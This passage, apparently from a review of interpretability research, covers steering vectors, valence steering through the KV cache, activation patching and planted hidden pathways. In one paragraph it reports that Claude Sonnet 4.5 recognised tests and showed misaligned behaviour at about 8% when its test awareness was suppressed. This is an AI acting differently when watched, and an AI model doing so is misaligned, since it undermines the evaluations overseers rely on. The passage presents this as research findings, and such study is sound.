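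This variation also bears on the null-space argument. In the linear approximation, the effect of a vector is $\alpha J(x)v$. If the same $v$ has different effects on different prompts, the Jacobian must be changing, which makes it less safe to assume that all prompts share a null space. (At high strengths, the approximation itself may fail instead.)

Fan and colleagues could partly predict the failures. A classifier predicted whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong from hidden states at the first few tokens of a response. It scored about 0.7 out of a perfect 1 on concepts absent from its training data. A developer could therefore adjust the steering strength early in a response without knowing why the vector works.

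### Is reliable control enough?

On this evidence, most trait vectors are what Joshi and colleagues call control handles. Joshi and colleagues give three reasons not to treat a control handle as a causal variable in the model's own computation: the vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may have the same effect, and it may work through a shortcut that the model does not normally use. Srivastav's direction meets more of their criteria than the formality and sentiment vectors do, because its effect is specific and removing it makes a difference in at least one place.

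Advocates of pragmatic interpretability reply that a way to control a behaviour is often all that a developer needs. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, recommends judging methods by how well they do on a task that stands in for the real goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The method worked though they had built the vector from a single pair of prompts and had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately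 or within 6 to 18 months, rather than on a full account of the model's mechanisms.

Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a stand-in task supports conclusions about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which the method would work on the task but fail at the goal. But they agree that different purposes need different evidence. Steering may require only the right group of dimensions, whereas editing a single fact requires a more exact match. If the purpose is to make replies more polite, it doesn't matter that many other vectors would also work, as long as this one works on the prompts users send.

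The Sonnet result has to meet a higher standard, because it was meant to show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The vector itself might have caused some of the misbehaviour, which would make 8% the wrong estimate. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness and not from side effects of the intervention. Comparing the vector with random vectors of the same size would help, as it did for language. So would applying the same vector in situations the model already believes are real, where removing suspicion of a test should change nothing.

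## Valence steering and choice: separating written text from hidden state

Researchers usually leave a steering vector on while the model writes, so the steered words become part of the model's input, as they do after a change to the logits. Suppose a vector makes a model describe a place gloomily, and the model later avoids that place. The vector may have had a lasting effect on the model's activations, or the model may just be responding to the gloomy description.

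Activations from earlier in a text can affect later words through the KV cache, which *Beyond tokens* (2026) defines as the collection of the attention heads' keys and values for all tokens and layers. The model stores them so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. If a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream halfway up the model, the keys and values in every higher layer change. The changed keys and values stay in the cache after the researcher switches the steering off.

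### Two zones and a choice

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed experiments to separate the two routes. They built a vector for valence, which is how good or bad a state is, from the difference between a model's average activations on 224 positive and 224 negative passages, and removed the ten directions in which neutral passages varied most. The positive passages depict contentment, absorption in a task, relief or serenity, and the negative ones distress, frustration, weariness or dread.

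Each session used two zones with meaningless names such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Over twelve turns, six for each zone, the researchers told the model which zone it was in and asked for a few sentences about its experience there. They picked one zone at random and, during its turns, added the vector at the model's middle layer with a dose $d$ between −1 (fully negative) and 1 (fully positive). They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

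They measured the preference with a choice margin. If $p_S(c)$ and $p_U(c)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the names of the steered and unsteered zones when it uses cache $c$, then

$$m(c) = \log p_S(c) - \log p_U(c)$$

A margin of 0 means no preference, and a margin of 1.78 means the steered zone's name is about six times as probable as the other.

Under full negative steering, the open model OLMo-2-32B wrote about oppressive silence and flickering lights in one zone, then chose the other. To find out how much the words alone contributed, Berg and Kaiser ran the finished transcript through the model again without steering. This gave a new cache for exactly the same text, and two quantities:

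$$\text{text channel} = m(c_{\text{unsteered}})$$

$$\text{hidden-state channel} = m(c_{\text{original}}) - m(c_{\text{unsteered}})$$

The text channel needs no baseline on average, because choosing the zone at random makes the expected margin zero when steering has no effect. In OLMo, both quantities rose with the dose. The text alone shifted the preference, and the original cache shifted it further.

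### Same words, different cache

The hidden-state channel in this design might still depend on text that the model wrote under steering. For instance, a model might favour a zone whose cheerful description matches a cheerful hidden state. In a second design, therefore, the model wrote all twelve descriptions without steering. The researchers then processed the finished text again and added the vector only at the tokens of one zone's turns. The two designs together cover four combinations:

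| Model writes the text | Model builds the cache | What can shift the margin |
|---|---|---|
| with steering | with steering | text and hidden state |
| with steering | without steering | text only |
| without steering | with steering | hidden state only |
| without steering | without steering | neither |

The original design estimates the hidden-state effect by subtracting the second row from the first, and the fixed-text design by subtracting the fourth from the third. If the effect of the hidden state depended strongly on the text, the two estimates would disagree. In a matched comparison, they differed detectably in only three of seven models, by 11–16% of the effect, so the effects of text and hidden state roughly add. The two effects can also oppose each other, and the preference could reverse when Berg and Kaiser reprocessed a cheerful description with negative steering.

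One OLMo session with fixed text shows why each session is compared with and without steering. The model had described Zone W6 as warm and cosy and Zone H0 as sterile, and it preferred W6 by 1.78 without steering. Positive steering at W6's tokens raised the margin to 3.53. Both figures include the preference that came from the descriptions, so subtracting the first from the second removes it and leaves a hidden-state effect of 1.75.

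In the fixed-text design, Berg and Kaiser found a robust effect in five of the seven models: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. In the original design, the pattern held in four of the seven.

### What the cache carries

Any push of this size might leave a trace in the cache, so the researchers repeated the fixed-text experiment with 24 random directions of the same length. In OLMo, these had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Random directions don't represent any particular concept, so Berg and Kaiser also built vectors for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow. In the five models, these moved the choice less than valence did. Some made the steered zone less attractive in both directions, which suggests a general aversion to disturbed text. But the concept vectors did not always work as intended.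 In Mistral, for example, pushing towards "indoor" made the model less likely to describe its surroundings as indoor, so that vector is a weaker control than it looks.

Steering might also make a zone's name more prominent, and so more likely as an answer to any question. The researchers tested this by asking which zone the model would avoid. A more prominent name should become more likely under both questions, whereas a more attractive zone should become less likely as the one to avoid. The effect reversed in all five models. They then combined the questions:

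$$m_{\text{combined}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(m_{\text{continue}} - m_{\text{avoid}})$$

This measure cancels any boost to the name that is equal under both questions. The valence direction had a larger effect on it than the strongest random direction in all seven models, although in Qwen3-32B the effect came entirely from the "avoid" question and in Gemma it shrank at the largest doses. The reversal is also evidence that the model uses the cached information as a state, because the same cache leads to opposite answers when the question changes.

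Steering might also corrupt the model's memory of a zone. Berg and Kaiser asked the models to repeat a description word for word, and accuracy stayed broadly constant as the dose rose in five of the seven. It fell in Gemma and Mistral, and Mistral is one of the models that show the choice effect. This test is limited because a model can copy a passage perfectly whether its cache represents the word "silence" as peaceful or oppressive.

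A version with no descriptions avoids this problem. The researchers told each model which zone it was in and left its replies empty, so the only text it could reinterpret was that statement. The valence effect remained positive in all seven models, and in every model except Gemma it was larger than the effect of every random direction.

The steering effect seems to depend on different parts of the cache in different models. Keys affect where later tokens attend, and values affect what information those tokens receive. The researchers combined the keys from a steered cache with the values from an unsteered one, and vice versa. Keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama, values accounted for most of it in Qwen3-14B, and both contributed in OLMo.

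In all these versions, the text describes the model's own visits. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the descriptions so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered only at the tokens describing her visits. The model's own choice moved about as much as before. The ratio of the two effects was 1.08 in OLMo, 1.01 in Qwen2.5 and 0.99 in Llama, though it varied with the wording of the question. The model also predicted what a third person, who had visited neither zone, would choose, and this prediction moved at least as much as the model's own choice. The cache therefore seems to hold something like "this zone is good", rather than a record of how the model's own visit went. Berg and Kaiser say their results do not establish whether the models experience anything.

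### From a shifted margin to a different choice

According to Berg and Kaiser, the hidden state is "sufficient to move choice in proportion to the steering dose". This claim is about the margin between the two options. In the session with Zones W6 and H0, the model named W6 both with and without steering, so the hidden state strengthened an existing preference. If the model could answer only with one of the two names, the margins would correspond to a probability of 86% for W6 without steering and 97% with it.

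To show that the hidden state is sufficient for the choice, researchers would take sessions in which the model would otherwise name the other zone and measure the fraction in which the steered cache changes its answer. This fraction would be Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency. It would depend on the descriptions as well as the vector, since a shift of 1.75 overturns a margin of −1 but not one of −3.

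The result also depends on the network that reads the cache. Berg and Kaiser applied one set of transcripts and one valence vector to OLMo at four stages of training. The hidden-state effect was small in the base model and came close to full strength only after direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. Vectors built separately at each stage had cosine similarities above 0.995, so the direction itself hardly changed. This suggests that activations can encode valence at a stage of training when it still has little effect on the model's choices.

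In a related experiment, OLMo had a tool that cleared any steering. The model used it on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, compared with 7% for random directions. Here, though, the steering was active while the model decided, and the model could also read what it had written under steering. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that this experiment does not separate the two channels.

### States that no prompt produces

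The fixed-text design pairs one text with different caches. This separates the effect of the cache from the effect of the text, but it also limits what we can infer about ordinary runs. In an ordinary run, the text determines the cache, apart from small rounding differences, so the hidden state can't carry valence that the text doesn't supply.

The experiment shows that a model will use valence information if a researcher puts it in the cache. It doesn't show whether the model uses the same direction when it reads ordinary cheerful or gloomy prose. Researchers could test this by removing the valence direction while a model reads unsteered descriptions. If the model normally relies on that direction, its preference for the zone with the more pleasant description should weaken.

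There is also a general proof that steering produces unnatural states. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, start from the fact that a model accepts only finitely many prompts, while its activations can take a continuous range of values. Let $r'(\Theta)$ be the activation that some prompt produces in a model with weights $\Theta$, and let $\tilde r(\Theta)$ be a steered activation from another prompt. They consider the squared distance between them:

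$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r'(\Theta) - \tilde r(\Theta)\rVert^2$$

This function equals its own Taylor series around every point and is not zero everywhere, so it can be zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero. Almost surely, then, no prompt produces exactly the steered activation.

The theorem concerns only exact matches, so it applies equally to a push too small to have any practical effect. We want to know how far the steered state is from natural ones, and whether that distance changes what later layers do. Mishra and colleagues also searched three models for prompts that produce matching states and found none that came close, but any such search covers a tiny share of the possible prompts.

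Researchers disagree about how much it matters if steering moves activations far from natural ones. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers pull disturbed activations back towards natural ones, and that steering works by pushing an activation from one natural region into another. If so, an artificial state could soon lead to fairly ordinary computation. By contrast, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that, on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, straight-line steering took activations far from their natural range and produced less natural-looking outputs than steering along a curve fitted to real activations.

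The valence effect doesn't require a very large push. At full dose, the vector was between 15% and 70% as long as a typical activation, depending on the model. In the three models that Berg and Kaiser tested at lower strengths, they still detected an effect at one thirty-second of the full dose, which in OLMo is about 1% of a typical activation's length. Such a small push is less likely to work only by forcing the model into an extreme state.

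### Forcing the original reasoning

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) also held the text fixed, but studied answers to factual questions. They gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is New York. What is the capital of France?" and let them reason before answering. They call an activation a belief in "New York" if it encodes New York while the model works on the question, whether or not the model treats the claim as true. To test whether an activation encodes New York, they patch it into an unrelated sentence and check whether the model then writes about New York.

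If the model was going to answer "Paris", they took an activation $h'$ that encoded "New York" and added it at regular intervals while the model reasoned, rescaling the result to its original length:

$$h \leftarrow (h + \alpha h')\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h + \alpha h'\rVert}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, this preserves the activation's length but can turn it most of the way towards $h'$, so the result may not be natural. The researchers counted a success whenever the difference between the two answers' logits moved in the intended direction, however slightly. On factual questions in Llama-3.3-70B, the intervention succeeded in 79% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Random noise of the same size succeeded in 53%, and an activation unrelated to either answer in 42%.

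With a slightly larger $\alpha$, the answer itself changed in 28% of cases, compared with 4.6% for noise and 6.5% for the unrelated activation. The 28% is much lower than the 79% success rate.

In all these runs, the model could write different reasoning, which could then have changed the answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues therefore repeated the intervention while forcing the model to reproduce its original reasoning up to the point where it gives its answer. The answer still changed in 19% of cases, which is good evidence for an effect that doesn't pass through the written text. The control figures come from the runs with free text, but noise and unrelated activations rarely changed the answer even there, so they probably can't account for most of the 19%.

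It is less clear what the later layers do with the added activation. The researchers chose $h'$ because the model could name New York from it, so adding it every ten tokens may work like repeatedly inserting "New York" for later attention heads to copy, without changing the visible text. Asking a different question would help here, as it did for the zones. If the model now treats New York as the capital of France, it should also change its answer when asked which river runs through the French capital.

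### An effect that came from averaging

Researchers can create an apparent effect by averaging over unlike examples, even when they know which channel they are testing. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into one step of a model's written reasoning, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The model sometimes ignored the error, sometimes corrected it, and sometimes followed it to a wrong answer. In Gemma-2-9B, they trained a probe to recognise continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer, then steered along the probe's direction to see whether this changed the outcome.

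An initial summary seemed to show a strong effect, with errors rising from 5.3% to as much as 30.3%. The effect disappeared when they separated the examples by how the model had behaved without steering:

| Behaviour without steering | Examples | Error rate across all steering strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the error | 66 | 0% |
| Corrects the error | 66 | 0–3% |
| Follows the error | 66 | 88–97% |

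If $w_k$ is the share of examples of kind $k$ and $r_k$ is their error rate, then

$$\text{pooled rate} = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

If the three groups are equal in size and have rates of about 0%, 0% and 94%, the pooled rate is 31% at any steering strength. A pooled rate of 5.3% would mean that only about 6% of the examples in the sample follow the error. No group responded to the steering, so the apparent rise seems to reflect a different mixture of examples. Random directions gave the same flat results. Berg and Kaiser's main comparison avoids this problem because it subtracts each session's own unsteered margin.

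Steering with a combination of eight directions, at the strongest setting, changed the model's behaviour on 14 of the 57 examples where it had followed the error (25%, confidence interval 15% to 37%). Jia and Mu describe this as partial control.

### The next name and the final answer

An intervention can also have a large effect on one outcome and almost none on another. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) studies puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B names several candidates while it reasons and then picks one. Just before the model wrote the name of one candidate, B, the researchers replaced its entire layer-20 activation with one from elsewhere in the same reasoning. The table shows which name the model then wrote.

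| Source of the new activation | Next name is C | Next name is B |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0% | 99.8% |
| Just before a mention of C | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| A random position | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| Just before another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| The original activation plus noise of matched size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The swap clearly transfers the candidate's identity, but the model's final answer changed in only 0.5% of the 397 examples (about two), compared with 0.3% (about one) without intervention.

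The same activation is therefore sufficient in context for the next name in most cases, but it had hardly any visible effect on the final answer. Calling it "sufficient for the model's answer" would confuse these two outcomes. Researchers who claim sufficiency need to specify which outcome they mean and how much later they measure it.

Success at the shorter range is also less impressive than it looks. Han and colleagues point out that the full activation just before a name must contain the information later layers use to produce it, much like the late neuron in the Nobel example.

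They call the experiment exploratory and warn that it does not show that the final answer is insensitive to the swap, because they had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none. They had also tried steering along the direction that most increased a probe's preference for another candidate. To check the method, they steered at the point where the model writes its final answer, and none of 400 answers changed. They therefore declared the steering test uninterpretable. Without this check, a reader might have taken the failure of steering as evidence that the answer was already fixed.

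The task may explain why the final answer was so stable. The model solved 98.7% of these puzzles and could still read the full puzzle after the swap. Jia and Mu found that a written error led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, which it usually gets right, but in 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. If the same holds for Qwen, a swapped name would change the answer more often on harder puzzles. The interventions also differ in size. Han and colleagues replaced one activation at one token, whereas Berg and Kaiser steered every token of up to six turns, and the effect of their steering was still present when the model chose at the end of the conversation.

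Some experimental models reason in a series of hidden vectors instead of words, so no text passes between their reasoning steps. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one of six such vectors to zero and let the model continue. In several models this changed 10–20% or more of the answers on school mathematics, but mostly less than 10% on common-sense questions, and the effect depended on which step they removed. They also stopped the reasoning early and checked whether the model could already answer correctly. If it could answer a common-sense question at all, it could usually do so within the first few steps, while on mathematics further steps often continued to help.

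## Planted pathways: right answers through the wrong mechanism

Han and colleagues replaced a whole activation to change the next name a model wrote, which also replaced everything else the activation encoded. An interchange intervention is narrower. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the model might follow, picks one of the algorithm's variables, and swaps only the part of the activation thought to encode that variable. The researcher then uses the algorithm to predict the model's output after each swap and counts how often the prediction is correct.

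The hard part is finding what to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a tiny network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$", where each input is 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons are

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. It is always right. One might guess that $h_1$ stores $x_1$ and $h_2$ stores $x_2$. To test this, take the input (0, 1) and replace $h_1$ with its value for (1, 1). If $h_1$ stored $x_1$, the network should now answer "true". But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it still answers "false". The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates it back before swapping, each coordinate holds one input and every swap gives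 the predicted answer.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns this rotation. In the formula that Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use, with $R$ for the learned transformation,

$$\hat h = R^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{target}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

$D$ selects the coordinates assigned to the variable. These come from the source run, and the rest come from the target run. If the variable occupies a single direction $v$ of length 1, and $R$ is a rotation, this becomes

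$$\hat h = h_{\text{target}} + (v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{target}})\,v$$

DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $R$ to make the algorithm's predicted output $c$ more probable after the swap. It minimises the average of $-\log p(c \mid x, \hat h)$ over many pairs of prompts. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps after which the model outputs $c$. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced as Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to swap. (Both versions use linear maps. Non-linear ones can fit far more algorithms, which creates a separate problem.)

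Geiger and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on two tasks, but the model stored the relevant relation in only one of them. In that task, a small network judged whether two pairs of symbols were both matching or both non-matching, and it stored whether each pair matched. In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another. It seemed to store whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but closer analysis showed that it stored the identities of the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation.

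A search like DAS selects a direction for its effect on the output, so any direction that produces the predicted answer qualifies, whether or not the model ordinarily uses it. Shih and colleagues instead built the subspace for their state edit from average activations.

### A direction made from two useless parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how changing activations can mislead. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between prompts, but no later component uses it, so they call it causally disconnected. The second is 0 on every prompt but would change the output if it were not, so they call it dormant.

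Let the source activation be (1, 0) and the target (0, 0). Swapping the disconnected coordinate changes nothing that matters, and swapping the dormant one replaces 0 with 0. Now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt 2$:

$$\hat h = (0,0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} - 0\right)\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The prompts differ in the disconnected coordinate, and patching along the diagonal adds half of that difference to the dormant coordinate. The dormant coordinate then has a value that no prompt gives it, and the output changes.

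The result can look exactly like a successful swap. Makelov and colleagues describe a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input $x$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. But patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ gives the hidden state $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of 5, the same output as replacing $h_3$ with its value at $x = 5$.

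MLPs can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's 3,072 neurons feed into an output of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on that output. The difference in dimensions guarantees this null space, whereas Venkatesh and Kurapath had to assume that their steering vectors had one.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the indirect object circuit, where S-Inhibition heads send the Name Movers a signal for the position of the name to avoid. They used DAS to find a direction carrying this signal in layer 8, between the two groups of heads, searching once in the MLP's neurons and once in the residual stream. They tested both directions on new names and sentence templates, and measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

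| What the researchers patch | Logit difference removed | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

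(Later components between them use every direction of the residual stream, so there "disconnected" means only that the Name Movers' queries ignore it.)

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the right answer. The residual direction kept most of its effect, and the S-Inhibition heads write to it in ordinary runs. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) also trained DAS on an MLP with random weights in the same place and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the one in the real MLP. The illusion therefore seems to depend on where the MLP sits rather than on what it has learned.

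Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing found little, perhaps because their edits opened dormant routes through MLPs that don't store those facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that changed the city the model gave for a landmark, but only when the directions included their disconnected parts. A similar intervention in layers 20 to 35 closely imitated ROME's edits, and its rewrite scores fell below 0.001 when they removed the disconnected part.

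### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions are common but do not consider them illusory. Their main objection is that the test can reject a direction that everyone considers correct. In the three-neuron network, that direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along this remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

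This calculation depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its length of 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect in this network, giving an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss even larger. Rescaling also restores the full effect of the illusory direction, because only one direction can affect the network's single output. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. The test therefore can't identify the illusion in this network, with or without rescaling.

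Their broader point doesn't depend on the example. Natural activations vary in many directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that faithfully follows a variable will often have a component along some of them. A disconnected part therefore doesn't discredit a direction by itself. The evidence against the MLP direction in GPT-2 is how much of the effect disappears when its disconnected part is removed.

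Wu and colleagues also question whether there was an effect to explain. The MLP patch found with DAS changed the answer about 4% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. But GPT-2's logit difference averages about 3.5 on this task, so the MLP patch removed about 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component in a circuit where several contribute.

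The criticism of the factual experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so DAS only had to find some way to produce the source prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues expect many directions to pass that test but few of them to work on other facts.

The two groups still disagree about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues concede that the patch might separate two real signals in the MLP that normally cancel. Wu and colleagues would treat such a pair as a discovery about the network's causal structure. Makelov and colleagues think such a pair is unlikely, because their account predicts a similar direction in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

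The experiment with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues on claims about how GPT-2 normally finds the name. If DAS succeeds just as well on an MLP that has learned nothing, its success on the real one can't show what that MLP learned. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.

### Ordinary values in unnatural combinations

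Grant and colleagues show that patches made entirely from natural values can produce unusual activations, as a steering vector 77 times as long as the natural change does. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. With enough swaps, this kind of patching can produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

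They also found measurable departures from the natural distribution in three kinds of experiment with real models: adding average differences, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and Boundless DAS.

Some unnatural changes to activations are harmless. If the unnatural part lies in a direction that all later computation ignores, the rest of the run is the same as without it. If a variable matters only through its sign, an unusual combination of values has no effect as long as the sign is right. Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim, though, because one that leaves the output intact could still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

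The misleading cases involve hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after an intervention. In Grant and colleagues' example, three units receive an activation with four entries, and the network chooses class A if the sum of the units' outputs is above 0. Each class has two natural activations. The researcher tries to change the network's choice from B to A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

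| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches switch the answer to A. One does it through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, while the other puts the three units into exactly the state that a natural A produces. Both patched activations are 0.87 from the nearest natural one, so distance at the patched layer doesn't distinguish the two cases here, but the units' outputs do.

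Grant and colleagues also suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest average of natural A activations and checking whether the effect survives. In this example it doesn't, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from the departure. But both patched activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is 0. So the check also rejects the patch that used only unit 1, because in this network even the midpoint of two natural A activations doesn't count as A.

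A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, which the network chooses when a separate context signal is strong enough. The signal's threshold is at least 1.25 without a patch, but it falls to 0.75 when unit 3 is active. A researcher who tested only weak context signals would see the expected answer, A, and miss the lower threshold.

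To reduce these risks, Grant and colleagues trained DAS with a penalty meant to keep each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the departure from natural activations without lowering interchange accuracy. In small synthetic tasks, a modified version of the penalty also made the learned directions work better on new classes. But the penalty discourages both harmless and misleading departures, and the paper leaves open how to distinguish them.

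### Planting pathways to get exact labels

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway, so there are no known cases to test a detector on. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by building the pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model chooses "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", and in the other, it chooses "is" or "are" after prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet".

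Each planted unit measures the input $\tilde x$ to a later MLP along a direction $u$ and becomes active only above a threshold:

$$a = \max(0,\ u\cdot\tilde x - b)$$

Liu and Chen set $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u\cdot\tilde x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. If an intervention pushes the later MLP's input past the threshold, the unit becomes active. They planted 24 units at a time, in four versions:

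- **Silent:** new units that add directly to the logits.
- **Hijack:** units that drive one existing neuron with a large effect on the answer.
- **Distributed:** units that drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** units that drive 128 existing neurons, each limited to values it takes on benchmark prompts, so that only their combination is unusual.

After each intervention, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off and recomputed the answer. They counted a successful intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it failed with those units off. They called an intervention pathway-dominated if the planted units supplied more than half of the logit difference in favour of its answer. They ran 1,405,500 interventions, including some on unmodified models.

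### Measuring distance, then clamping

Liu and Chen first tried to identify the wrong-mechanism successes by how unnatural the patched activation was. One score measured its distance to the nearest natural activation, and another measured its distance to the flat surface that best fits the 30 nearest natural activations. They evaluated each score by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

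On the pronoun task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, for every model and kind of pathway. On the verb task, they never exceeded 0.62. Interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often *closer* to natural activations than those that succeeded through the right one. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change in activations can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. More complex distance measures sometimes did better, but not consistently.

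Their alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution or HPC, looks at the later layers. For every later MLP neuron at the last token, they recorded its range in natural runs that gave the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeated the intervention with each neuron clamped to its range, one layer at a time. If $LD$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $LD_{\text{clamped}}$ the value with clamping, then

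$$HPC = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |LD|}$$

Suppose the median is 3, and an intervention gives a logit difference of 4, which clamping reduces to −0.5. The HPC is 4.5/3 = 1.5, so unusual neuron values contributed 1.5 times a typical natural margin. A departure that has no effect on later layers gives an HPC of 0.

The table shows the range of average scores across the four models and two tasks. The last column gives the scores for a version that first moves each later layer's activity onto the flat surface fitted to its 30 nearest natural neighbours.

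| Planted pathway | Local distance at the patched site | HPC with clamping | HPC with local projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores partly follow from how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. Clamping a new silent unit to its natural range switches it off, which nearly matches their definition, so they treat the three easier kinds as a sanity check. The scores also depend on the averaging method. When Liu and Chen pooled all of GPT-2's pronoun interventions instead of averaging over set-ups, clamping scored 0.68 to 0.77 on these kinds.

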